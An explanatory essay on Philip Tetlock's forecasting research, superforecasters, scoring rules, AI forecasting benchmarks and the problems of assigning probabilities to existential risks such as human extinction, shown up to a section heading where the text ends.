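# Philip Tetlock, Joe Walker's podcast and the forecasting of existential risk

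## Joe Walker's podcast and Philip Tetlock's public views on forecasting

Philip Tetlock is a social psychologist and a professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. For about four decades he has measured how well people predict political and economic events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that specialists often did little better than informed outsiders. He updated the book after the 2016 US election. Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* cites that election as a new example of poor expert forecasting, because so many forecasters had expected a solid win for Hillary Clinton. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, describes the Good Judgment Project, his team of volunteers in a forecasting competition run by the US intelligence services. Tetlock called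 the team's most accurate members, originally about the top 2% in a year, superforecasters.

Joe Walker, an Australian interviewer, hosts The Joe Walker Podcast (formerly The Jolly Swagman Podcast), which he runs largely alone. He holds long conversations with scholars, founders and public officials. Several of his guests have written about uncertainty, including the statistician Harry Crane, the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King and the trader and essayist Nassim Taleb. It is unconfirmed whether Tetlock has appeared on the show; his well-documented conversations about forecasting were with other hosts. One of them, Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, was Walker's guest in 2018.

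### Forecasts with numbers in them

Commentators mostly forecast in words. A columnist who writes that a coup "could" follow an election can't be shown to be wrong, because "could" might mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. In a forecasting tournament, each question specifies an event and a deadline, such as whether a given government will fall before 31 December, and forecasters answer with a probability. After the deadline, somebody checks what happened, which forecasters call the resolution of the question.

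We can learn very little about a forecaster from one resolved question. If she gave the government a 30% chance of falling and it fell, she may have judged badly, or this may have been one of the three times in ten that such an event happens. To test her calibration, we need many forecasts. We can take every event to which she gave 30% and count how many happened. If about 30% did, and her 10% and 80% forecasts came true about 10% and 80% of the time, she is well calibrated. The events don't have to resemble each other. We can count a currency crisis together with a border clash, which is how we can use the method for events that happen only once.

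Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. Suppose it rains on 24 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 24% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, distinguishes the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't. She says 80% on 20 days, of which 16 are wet, and 10% on the other 80, of which 8 are wet.

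The Brier score, the usual measure in Tetlock's work, registers both qualities. For a forecast p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (p − o)², averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. The first forecaster scores about 0.18 and the second about 0.10, while someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for a forecast p is

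(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is luck, which nobody can remove. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants a low score does best by stating the probability she believes, without exaggerating or hedging towards the middle.

Forecasters usually get their first estimate from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If one in ten governments in a similar position has fallen within a year, 10% is a sensible starting point, and the forecaster then adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the government in question. Psychologists call the first step the outside view and the second the inside view. People tend to skip the first because they find the details of the case much more interesting.

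An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined. There are no past cases to base a forecast on, but people still give probabilities, which in the debate over AI are called P(doom), for "probability of doom". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) is suspicious of this practice. He jokes that, with too many considerations to hold in one's head, one might as well make up a number. His example is Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

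Hubinger's forecast is fairly well formed for its kind because it has an event and a time limit, and many P(doom) figures have neither. Two people who agree about the yearly risk can quote very different figures if they use different time limits. A steady risk of 10% per decade, which is about 1% a year, compounds over a century to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or roughly 65%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was an attempt to ask such questions under tournament rules. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) covers it at length.

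### Tetlock in conversation

Tetlock spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2017 and 2019, and to the economist Tyler Cowen in April 2020. All three conversations took place before the 2022 tournament, so they don't reflect its results.

Tetlock uses the Cold War as an example of an argument that nobody can settle. In 80,000 Hours' *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters*, the second of the two interviews, he recalls how each side explained the Soviet collapse. Conservatives thought it obvious that without Ronald Reagan's military build-up, the Soviet leaders would have seen weakness and pushed further. Liberals thought the Soviet economy was failing anyway and that Reagan had wasted hundreds of billions of dollars. Knowing the outcome didn't settle the argument, because the two sides disagreed about what would have happened without the build-up. Tetlock observes that people can stay entrenched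 in such positions indefinitely.

Existential risk raises the same problem. If a century passes without catastrophe, those who gave warnings will credit the precautions, and those who dismissed the warnings will say there was never any danger. Recording probabilities in advance helps only if the two groups also disagree on shorter-term questions that resolve while they are still alive to compare scores.

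Tetlock is more moderate about experts than his reputation suggests. His early research became famous for the finding that, in Nathan Labenz's paraphrase, an attentive reader of the New York Times can at least compete with specialists at prediction. Labenz, who had joined Tetlock's forecasting team around 2011, interviewed him in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. Tetlock recalled that the result had bothered a lot of people, but said it "doesn't give us license to ignore subject-matter experts." There is good reason for that caution, because the attentive reader relies on what reporters learn from specialists, and her forecasts would get worse without them. The comparison tends to hide this dependence. The finding is mainly evidence about who should turn knowledge into a probability, and much less about who should supply the knowledge.

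In the 2017 interview, Wiblin raised the question of how far people should trust their own judgement over other people's. Some people in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) were then defending the view, which 80,000 Hours called very radical, that people should almost ignore their own inside view or give it no more weight than anyone else's.

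The arithmetic of averaging gives that view some support and also sets a limit to it. Suppose n people each make an estimate whose error has variance σ², and suppose the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If people's errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging a hundred estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth of one person's. If ρ = 0.5, the variance stays above half of one person's, however large the crowd. Averages therefore deserve deference, but people who defer before reporting their own view raise ρ and make the average less accurate for everyone. They can avoid this by contributing an independent estimate to the pool and acting on the pooled estimate. In a small field where most people have read the same few books and talk to each other constantly, ρ is probably high, so the number of people who agree is weaker evidence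 than it seems.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox*, Cowen asks whether people even want accuracy from forecasters. Tetlock answers that it is only one of the things they want. They also go to forecasters for ideological assurance, for entertainment and to spare themselves regret. The wish to avoid regret was easy to understand in April 2020, when governments that had not taken the threat of a pandemic seriously were publicly regretting it.

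Regret is the motive that matters most for catastrophes, and it conflicts with calibration. A forecaster who correctly gives each of twenty disasters a 5% chance can expect to look like an alarmist nineteen times. An official who dreads the one that happens may well want a higher figure. It is cleaner to estimate the probability and the size of the loss separately. A 5% chance of losing a million lives is an expected loss of 50,000 lives, which can justify a great deal of spending even if nobody calls the event likely. Forecasters who raise their probabilities because the stakes are high count the stakes twice. Tetlock describes the best forecasters as foxes, in Isaiah Berlin's sense of people who know many things, while hedgehogs know one big thing, and he credits them with being able to handle conflicting values.

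Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell towards chance about five years out. They see no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 go far beyond that limit, and Tetlock's authority as the researcher who identified superforecasters doesn't extend to them just because superforecasters made some of them.

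Both 80,000 Hours interviews discuss AI as a means of forecasting. At the time of the first, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock was working on the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which aimed to combine human and machine judgement. The listed topics of the second, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, include why extrapolation algorithms do so well. These very simple rules project a recent trend forward, and in *Expert Political Judgment* they beat most of the human experts.

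AI forecasting has since improved a lot. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes one company founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, and another whose system beat the stock market by 25%. The post takes these results as the moment, long predicted for 2026 or 2027, when AI overtakes the best human forecasters. However, bets and share prices settle quickly and give forecasters constant correction, so success in these markets does not solve Tetlock's ten-year problem.

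### Doubts from Walker's guests

Walker has given AI less airtime than most similar interviewers, although he discussed artificial general intelligence with the economist Larry Summers in 2024 and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama in 2025. Asked about this in *2025 Retrospective* (Walker, 2025), he said he chooses topics by how much he can add that listeners wouldn't otherwise get. In 2023 he had thought AI badly underrated. By 2025 everyone was covering it, and he reckoned that an interview with the head of an AI laboratory might take three or four weeks of preparation. He had also begun to doubt that scaling up language models would lead to general intelligence, though he offered this as the opinion of a "complete rank amateur" and gave no probability.

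In August 2020, Walker interviewed Mervyn King on *The Joe Walker Podcast* about *Radical Uncertainty*, the book King wrote with the economist John Kay. The book distinguishes uncertainty that can be resolved, by looking something up or from a known distribution such as the fall of dice, from radical uncertainty, where we don't know enough even to list the possible outcomes. Kay and King argue that probabilities give a false air of knowledge under radical uncertainty, and that decision-makers do better to ask what is going on and choose a course that would still be tolerable if they turned out to be wrong.

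One of Kay and King's cases is the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Before the raid, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30 or 40% to 95%. Kay and King think these figures obscured what Obama needed to understand, which was that nobody knew. Tetlock and Gardner draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same advice in *Superforecasting*. They think the range of estimates is informative and that the estimates should be averaged. If the advisers are relying on different evidence, they think the final estimate should be further from 50% than the average.

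Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome can't show which reading is better. Tetlock's side has the stronger case when a forecaster has a record on other questions, because the record shows whether her 70% estimates are reliable. Kay and King's case grows stronger the less a question resembles the ones in her record, and few questions resemble them less than extinction.

The physicist David Deutsch, another of Walker's guests, has a more principled objection. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he keeps the word prediction for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and calls it prophecy when people claim to know what is not yet knowable. The growth of knowledge is his main example of the unknowable, because anyone who could predict next century's discoveries would already have made them. A probability of extinction from AI by 2100 depends on just such discoveries,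 including whatever people learn about making AI safe. (Taleb, whom Walker interviewed in September 2024 according to Play Podcasts' *The Joe Walker Podcast*, objects on different grounds, to do with how much of the total harm comes from the rarest events.)

Deutsch's argument has much less force against a question that closes in six months, because most of the relevant knowledge already exists, and Tetlock's forecasters earned their reputation on such short questions. Over ten years or more, the two men's views are closer than one would expect from the word "superforecaster", but they still disagree about whether to write down a number at all. A finance ministry dividing its money between pandemic vaccines and AI safety research acts on some view of the relative dangers. If it doesn't write that view down, nobody can score it later or ask the ministry why it changed.

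## How superforecasters are identified and how accurate they are

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that if experts could differ that much, it was unclear what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock decided to score their forecasts.

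### The experts in *Expert Political Judgment*

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living and followed their forecasts for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. One question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and another whether growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted a talk by Tetlock, gives the total as 28,000 forecasts, while a review of the book in the *International Journal of Forecasting* (2007) gives 82,361. The second number is about three times the first, probably because the review counted each of the three outcomes separately.

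Some of the methods Tetlock compared with the experts were deliberately crude. One gave all three outcomes the same chance, which matches the average result of a chimpanzee throwing darts at the list. Another was the simple extrapolation that beat most of the experts. The experts struggled to beat even the chimpanzee on some kinds of question. Formal statistical models, which use past data to estimate how one quantity depends on others, did better than every human group and every simple rule, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. But the experts were not the worst forecasters in the study, and Collins concludes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts forecast badly but still do better than other people.

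Their main fault was overconfidence. Tetlock recalled in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that when experts said they were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time. The Brier score, (p − o)², shows what this costs. On an event that happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and one of 60% scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.36. Confidence therefore pays only when the forecaster is right often enough. Someone who says 85% about events that happen 67.5% of the time adds (0.85 − 0.675)², or about 0.03, to her average score. (Tetlock's later tournaments added the squared error on the "no" side as well, which doubles every score and leaves the rankings unchanged.)

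Conservatives did no better or worse than liberals. Style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to separate the foxes, who hold their conclusions tentatively, from the hedgehogs. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a commentary on the book, describes the foxes' advantage in accuracy as significant. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit. But Tetlock told Conversations with Tyler that great scientific achievements often come from hedgehogs.

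The experts in this study worked alone and without training in forecasting. People might forecast much more accurately under better conditions.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested that possibility with a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams took part, including the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament attracted more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. The questions covered topics such as the Syrian civil war, Spanish bond yields and whether Greece would leave the eurozone. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) notes that they generally concerned events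 more than a month but less than a year away.

The project's volunteers submitted probabilities online and could revise them as news arrived. In the first year, Tetlock and Mellers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training. Random assignment makes the evidence on training and teamwork fairly strong, because the groups otherwise differed only by chance.

Training took about an hour and covered base rates, averaging and common biases. According to Tetlock and Gardner's book, it improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the whole year. Simply telling people to be less confident produces underconfidence, so trainers taught forecasters to watch for opposite errors, such as changing their minds too slowly and overreacting to headlines. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* also lists "Fermi-izing", or breaking a question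 into parts that are easier to estimate, among the practices linked to accuracy.

Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on average. Members had to explain their reasoning to each other, and the best teams found ways to divide the research. Tetlock thinks their most important quality was that they could disagree without pushing a colleague into defending a position out of pride.

At the end of each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in teams of their own. These superforecasters tended to score at least one standard deviation above the norm on tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to find patterns in unfamiliar problems), though few were geniuses. They treated their beliefs as hypotheses. They also persisted, which mattered because many people refuse to put numbers on one-off events and so never get practice. Tetlock and Gardner report that forecasters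 became 50% more accurate after joining an elite team. Michael Story, a superforecaster, said in Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) that teamwork extended the group's lead over the project's other forecasters to 65%.

A forecaster who finishes near the top of thousands has probably been lucky as well as skilful, so we should expect her to finish closer to the average the following year. Tetlock and Gardner put the correlation between a forecaster's results in consecutive years at about 0.65. With that correlation, if scores followed a bell curve, the top 2% would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the first year and about 1.6 in the second. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that the superforecasters as a group didn't move closer to the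 average in either of the next two years. However, about 30% of them dropped out of the top 2% each year.

So the skill is real, but it is harder to tell how much of it belongs to the individual, because the project gave superforecasters new colleagues at the same time as it selected them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams shared more news and asked each other more questions than other forecasters did. A superforecaster working alone might do noticeably worse.

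### Combining the forecasts

For its official entry, the project used an algorithm to combine its volunteers' forecasts. The algorithm averaged them, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then moved the average further from 50%, a step that Tetlock calls extremizing.

In his version of the bin Laden case, every adviser says 70%, each relying on different evidence and without having talked to the others. In such cases the project's algorithm raised 70% to roughly 85%.

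The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3. If we start from even odds and receive two independent pieces of evidence, each of which would justify 70% by itself, we multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Five such pieces would take us to nearly 99%. Answering 0.85 therefore assumes the whole room has about two independent pieces of evidence, which seems sensible for people who follow the same news.

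Extremizing is risky because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.85 lowers the score from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.72 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if such events happen more than 77.5% of the time. Tetlock said that extremizing won the tournament for his team but "did occasionally crash and burn", for instance when the algorithm lowered an event's probability too fast as a deadline approached and the event happened at the last minute.

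In 2012 the combined forecast was outperforming 99.8% of the people whose answers went into it. Tetlock entered as a forecaster that year. He could have copied the combined forecast on every question, but he thought it was too aggressive on some and tried to improve on it. He finished in the middle of the superforecasters.

The project also tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities made forecasts more accurate. If rounding forecasts such as 65% to the nearest 10% does not worsen a forecaster's average score, the extra precision added nothing. Tetlock estimates that forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on questions of this kind, compared with the seven that US intelligence reports then used. Nobody has shown comparable precision for very small probabilities, such as 0.1% and 1%, which most forecasts of catastrophe involve.

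### The comparison with intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post that the project's top forecasters were about 30% more accurate than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret information. People have repeated the claim ever since, often as proof that superforecasters beat experts.

The best available evidence for this claim is an unpublished 2015 document by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which makes a rather different comparison. It compares the Good Judgment Project's combined forecast with a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell contracts on future events and the price serves as a probability. The market ran on a classified network that only US government intelligence analysts could use. In the tournament's third year, the combined forecast had an average error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than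 the market's 0.23.

Tim Oliver, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the winning forecast came from thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. He also notes that the data run from August 2013 to May 2014, so Ignatius can't have seen the full results when he wrote his column. Ignatius may have had early figures or a separate classified comparison. In an endnote to *Superforecasting*, Tetlock offers to bet his reputation that the superforecasters beat the analysts in every year they could be compared, but outsiders can't check this.

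The two sides also combined opinions differently. The analysts' market had few traders and little or no prize money, and Tetlock says such a market is not a robust test of what markets can do. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect a good algorithm beating a thin market. To find out how much, someone would have to collect probabilities from the analysts and run them through the project's algorithm.

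The market also may not have represented the analysts' best work, since they usually produce written reports. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found in 2018 that the market was more accurate than such reports, but readers had to infer probabilities from the reports' wording. Mandel (2019) disputed their conclusion in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*.

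*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, reports 99% confidence that good forecasters beat the general public and far less confidence that they beat experts. That seems right. The tournament showed that volunteers without access to secret information can produce excellent forecasts when someone combines their answers well. It provides much weaker evidence that a superforecaster would beat a specialist who had the same training and practice.

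### AI systems against skilled forecasters

In 2020 Tetlock saw no evidence that machine intelligence could handle questions like those in the IARPA tournament, for which base rates are hard to find. AI systems now answer such questions about as accurately as the best human forecasters. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models still couldn't compete, but he reversed his opinion a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he credits the models' ability to do research. A system from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

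ForecastBench is the only benchmark that directly compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, runs it with two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions cover series such as share prices and conflict deaths, and "market" questions come from prediction platforms. The research group Epoch AI notes that a model can't have memorised the answers, because the events haven't happened yet.

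In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of the superforecasters leading by at least as much as they did. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table of dataset questions.

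The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is unfair to the models because it compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This objection applies less to Cassi's system because it combines several models.

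The market questions have a more serious weakness, because forecasters see the current market price and can copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none clearly beat the price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Copying can't explain the results on dataset questions, but the market questions provide little evidence about whether AI systems or superforecasters can improve on the market price.

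Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and machines answer about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten reported that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third. An AI system won the summer cup in September, which Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes as the first AI victory. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins, and de Neufville compares the cups to exhibition matches.

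Metaculus also runs a more controlled contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The score for each question is, in essence, 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by about 20 points, which means that they typically gave the true outcome only 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so the teams were effectively level. (Good Judgment's article cites Metaculus's professionals as winning by a large margin, which was true in 2025.)

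The best individual humans may still have an edge. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Selecting forecasters mattered for the bots much as it had for Tetlock's volunteers, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, found that rescaling the bots' probabilities afterward, a statistical correction related to extremizing, improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

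Nearly all of these questions resolve within months, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how far the machines' success extends to other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments would most like to have these forecasts, because they concern the effects of government choices. They are also harder to score because, as with Reagan's military build-up, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

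## Why rare catastrophes are hard to forecast

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions of moderate difficulty. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the IARPA tournament used events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because everyone does equally well on questions that are very easy or nearly impossible. The disputed probabilities of human extinction this century are often around 1% or lower, below that range. Extinction has also never happened, nobody could record it if it did, and most of today's forecasters will be dead before the century ends.

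### Starting without a base rate

Forecasters who want an outside view of extinction must first decide which past events it resembles. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is never a clearly correct reference class, the set of past events used to calculate a base rate. Past coin tosses are a reliable guide to the next one. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for insurers. For political events, the right choice is much less clear. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro. It looked unique in 2015 because no country had ever left, but a forecaster could also treat it as one case of a broader class of events.

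Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for events that have never happened, shows how much a forecast can depend on where the count starts. After n periods without the event, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance in the next period. Humans have existed for about 30,000 decades, so the chance of extinction in the next decade is about 0.003%. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons began a new era has only eight decades to count, and the same rule gives 10%.

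### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this century a 1% chance and another gives it 5%. Survival would be very weak evidence for the lower forecast, even though the higher forecast's squared error would be 25 times as large (0.0025 against 0.0001). The first forecaster gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it 95%, so survival shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. It would take about 73 independent risks of this kind, all passing without disaster, to favour the lower forecaster by 20 to 1. Even if the 1% forecasts were all correct, the chance that all 73 pass would be only 0.99⁷³, or 48%.

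Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that we will never know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war.

Extinction adds a further distortion, because people can score a forecast only if they survive. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only when both outcomes count. If only survival counts, a forecast that gives extinction a probability of p always scores p². Lower scores are better, so the best forecast is 0% whatever the true risk. A tournament that paid its prizes in 2100 would therefore reward forecasters for understating the risk of extinction before then.

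The Brier score also does little to separate small probabilities. If the disaster happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and one of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the first probability is ten times the second. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score instead. With a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to what happened, the two forecasts score 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. But when nothing happens, the penalties are 0.010 and 0.001, so some disasters must still occur before this score can distinguish between forecasters.

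People also tend to exaggerate tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them and to ignore them otherwise. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to practise on simulated worlds, where disasters can happen as often as the training requires. They admit that skills learned on one kind of problem often fail to carry over to another.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock based his view that expert accuracy fades within about five years on a study in which most forecasts ran for five years or less. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the study had no data on whether longer forecasts were futile.

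Old predictions are of limited use for judging how accurate long-range forecasts are. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that many were too vague to score or depended on information that nobody can now find. Some were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population is relatively easy to forecast because it changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

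Tetlock had some better material in his own files. In 1988 he had asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. He repeated the exercise with 34 people in 1997 and added 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Some participants were specialists in the subject and the others were well-educated generalists. By the last deadlines in 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared themselves nuclear powers, and 9 of the 40 border questions had ended in a change.

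The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns show the score for forecasting every case with a probability equal to the event's actual frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
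| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy declined over longer time horizons but did not vanish. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on engineering that specialists understand well, while nobody has an equally good theory of why states break up.

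These results are evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, but they are narrow. Only three countries crossed the line, so luck may explain much of the specialists' advantage. Tetlock also chose slow-moving subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over the period, which excludes anything as rare as extinction. Participants answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who thought the probability was 3% had to round down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros.

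One question from 1997 comes closer to existential risk. Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Proliferation specialists gave average forecasts of 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%, and the other forecasters gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists' 25-year forecast was more accurate. But 25 years without nuclear use favor a forecast of 11% over one of 18% by a factor of only 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09, and if someone had used a weapon in those years, the other forecasters would have been more accurate.

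We can check such forecasts for consistency before 2097. A steady risk of 5% a decade compounds to 40% over a century, which matches the specialists' average. A risk of 13% a decade compounds to 75%, far above the 42% that the others gave. Perhaps they expected the danger to fade, but people also tend to adjust too little when a question covers a longer period. A consistent forecaster can still be wrong, and the two groups gave nearly the same figure for the century despite this difference in consistency.

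### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb objects to yes-or-no forecasting questions. Deaths in wars and pandemics are fat-tailed, which means that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. A question about whether a war will kill more than a million people doesn't cover how far the death toll might exceed a million.

Suppose there is a 10% chance in the next decade of a war that kills more than a million people. Suppose also that the chance of such a war killing more than x million is x^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The average toll of such a war is then α/(α − 1) million, which is 3 million if α is 1.5 and 11 million if α is 1.1. A forecaster who says 10% has the same expected Brier score in either case, but a government planning hospitals or shelters faces nearly four times the expected loss if α is 1.1.

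Taleb and his co-authors therefore want analysts to estimate the whole curve with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations. In 2022 they called superforecasting a "masquerade" that offered sports-like tournaments in place of this work.

Tetlock and colleagues reply to Taleb that superforecasting was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve soon, not to estimate the probability of extreme events. They compare his complaint to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

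They also argue that the two programmes complement each other. Anyone who warns of threats must trade missed threats against false alarms, and better forecasters can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, based loosely on tournament results, superforecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, while ordinary forecasters must accept them in 67%. How cautious to be is a separate decision for policymakers.

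The advantage shrinks in practice when real threats are rare. If one candidate threat in a thousand is real, then at those rates superforecasters would raise about 600 false alarms for every real threat they caught, and ordinary forecasters about 800. The rates themselves are doubtful for threats this rare, since they come from questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the gains from their methods probably fall towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they disappear.

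Their best argument is that limiting strong precautions to systemic risks, as Taleb would, still requires somebody to judge how likely each claimed risk is. Taleb accepts that some claims are frivolous, and without such judgments anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology. People have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and Taleb tried to write a joint paper in 2013 but never finished it, partly because Tetlock thought it would cost too much to protect institutions against every extreme shock without setting priorities.

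I think Taleb is right that we can learn little about the size of extreme losses from a good record on yes-or-no questions. I also agree with Tetlock that we still need probabilities even if we take precautions.

Extinction is unusual in this dispute because the size of the loss is fixed, so a yes-or-no question leaves nothing out. The shape of the tail still matters to anyone who extrapolates the risk of extinction from smaller disasters. In the example above, the chance that a war which has killed a million people goes on to kill all 8 billion is about 1 in 716,000 if α is 1.5 and about 1 in 20,000 if α is 1.1. A few dozen past wars are too little data to determine which value is right.

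### Precursors and conditional questions

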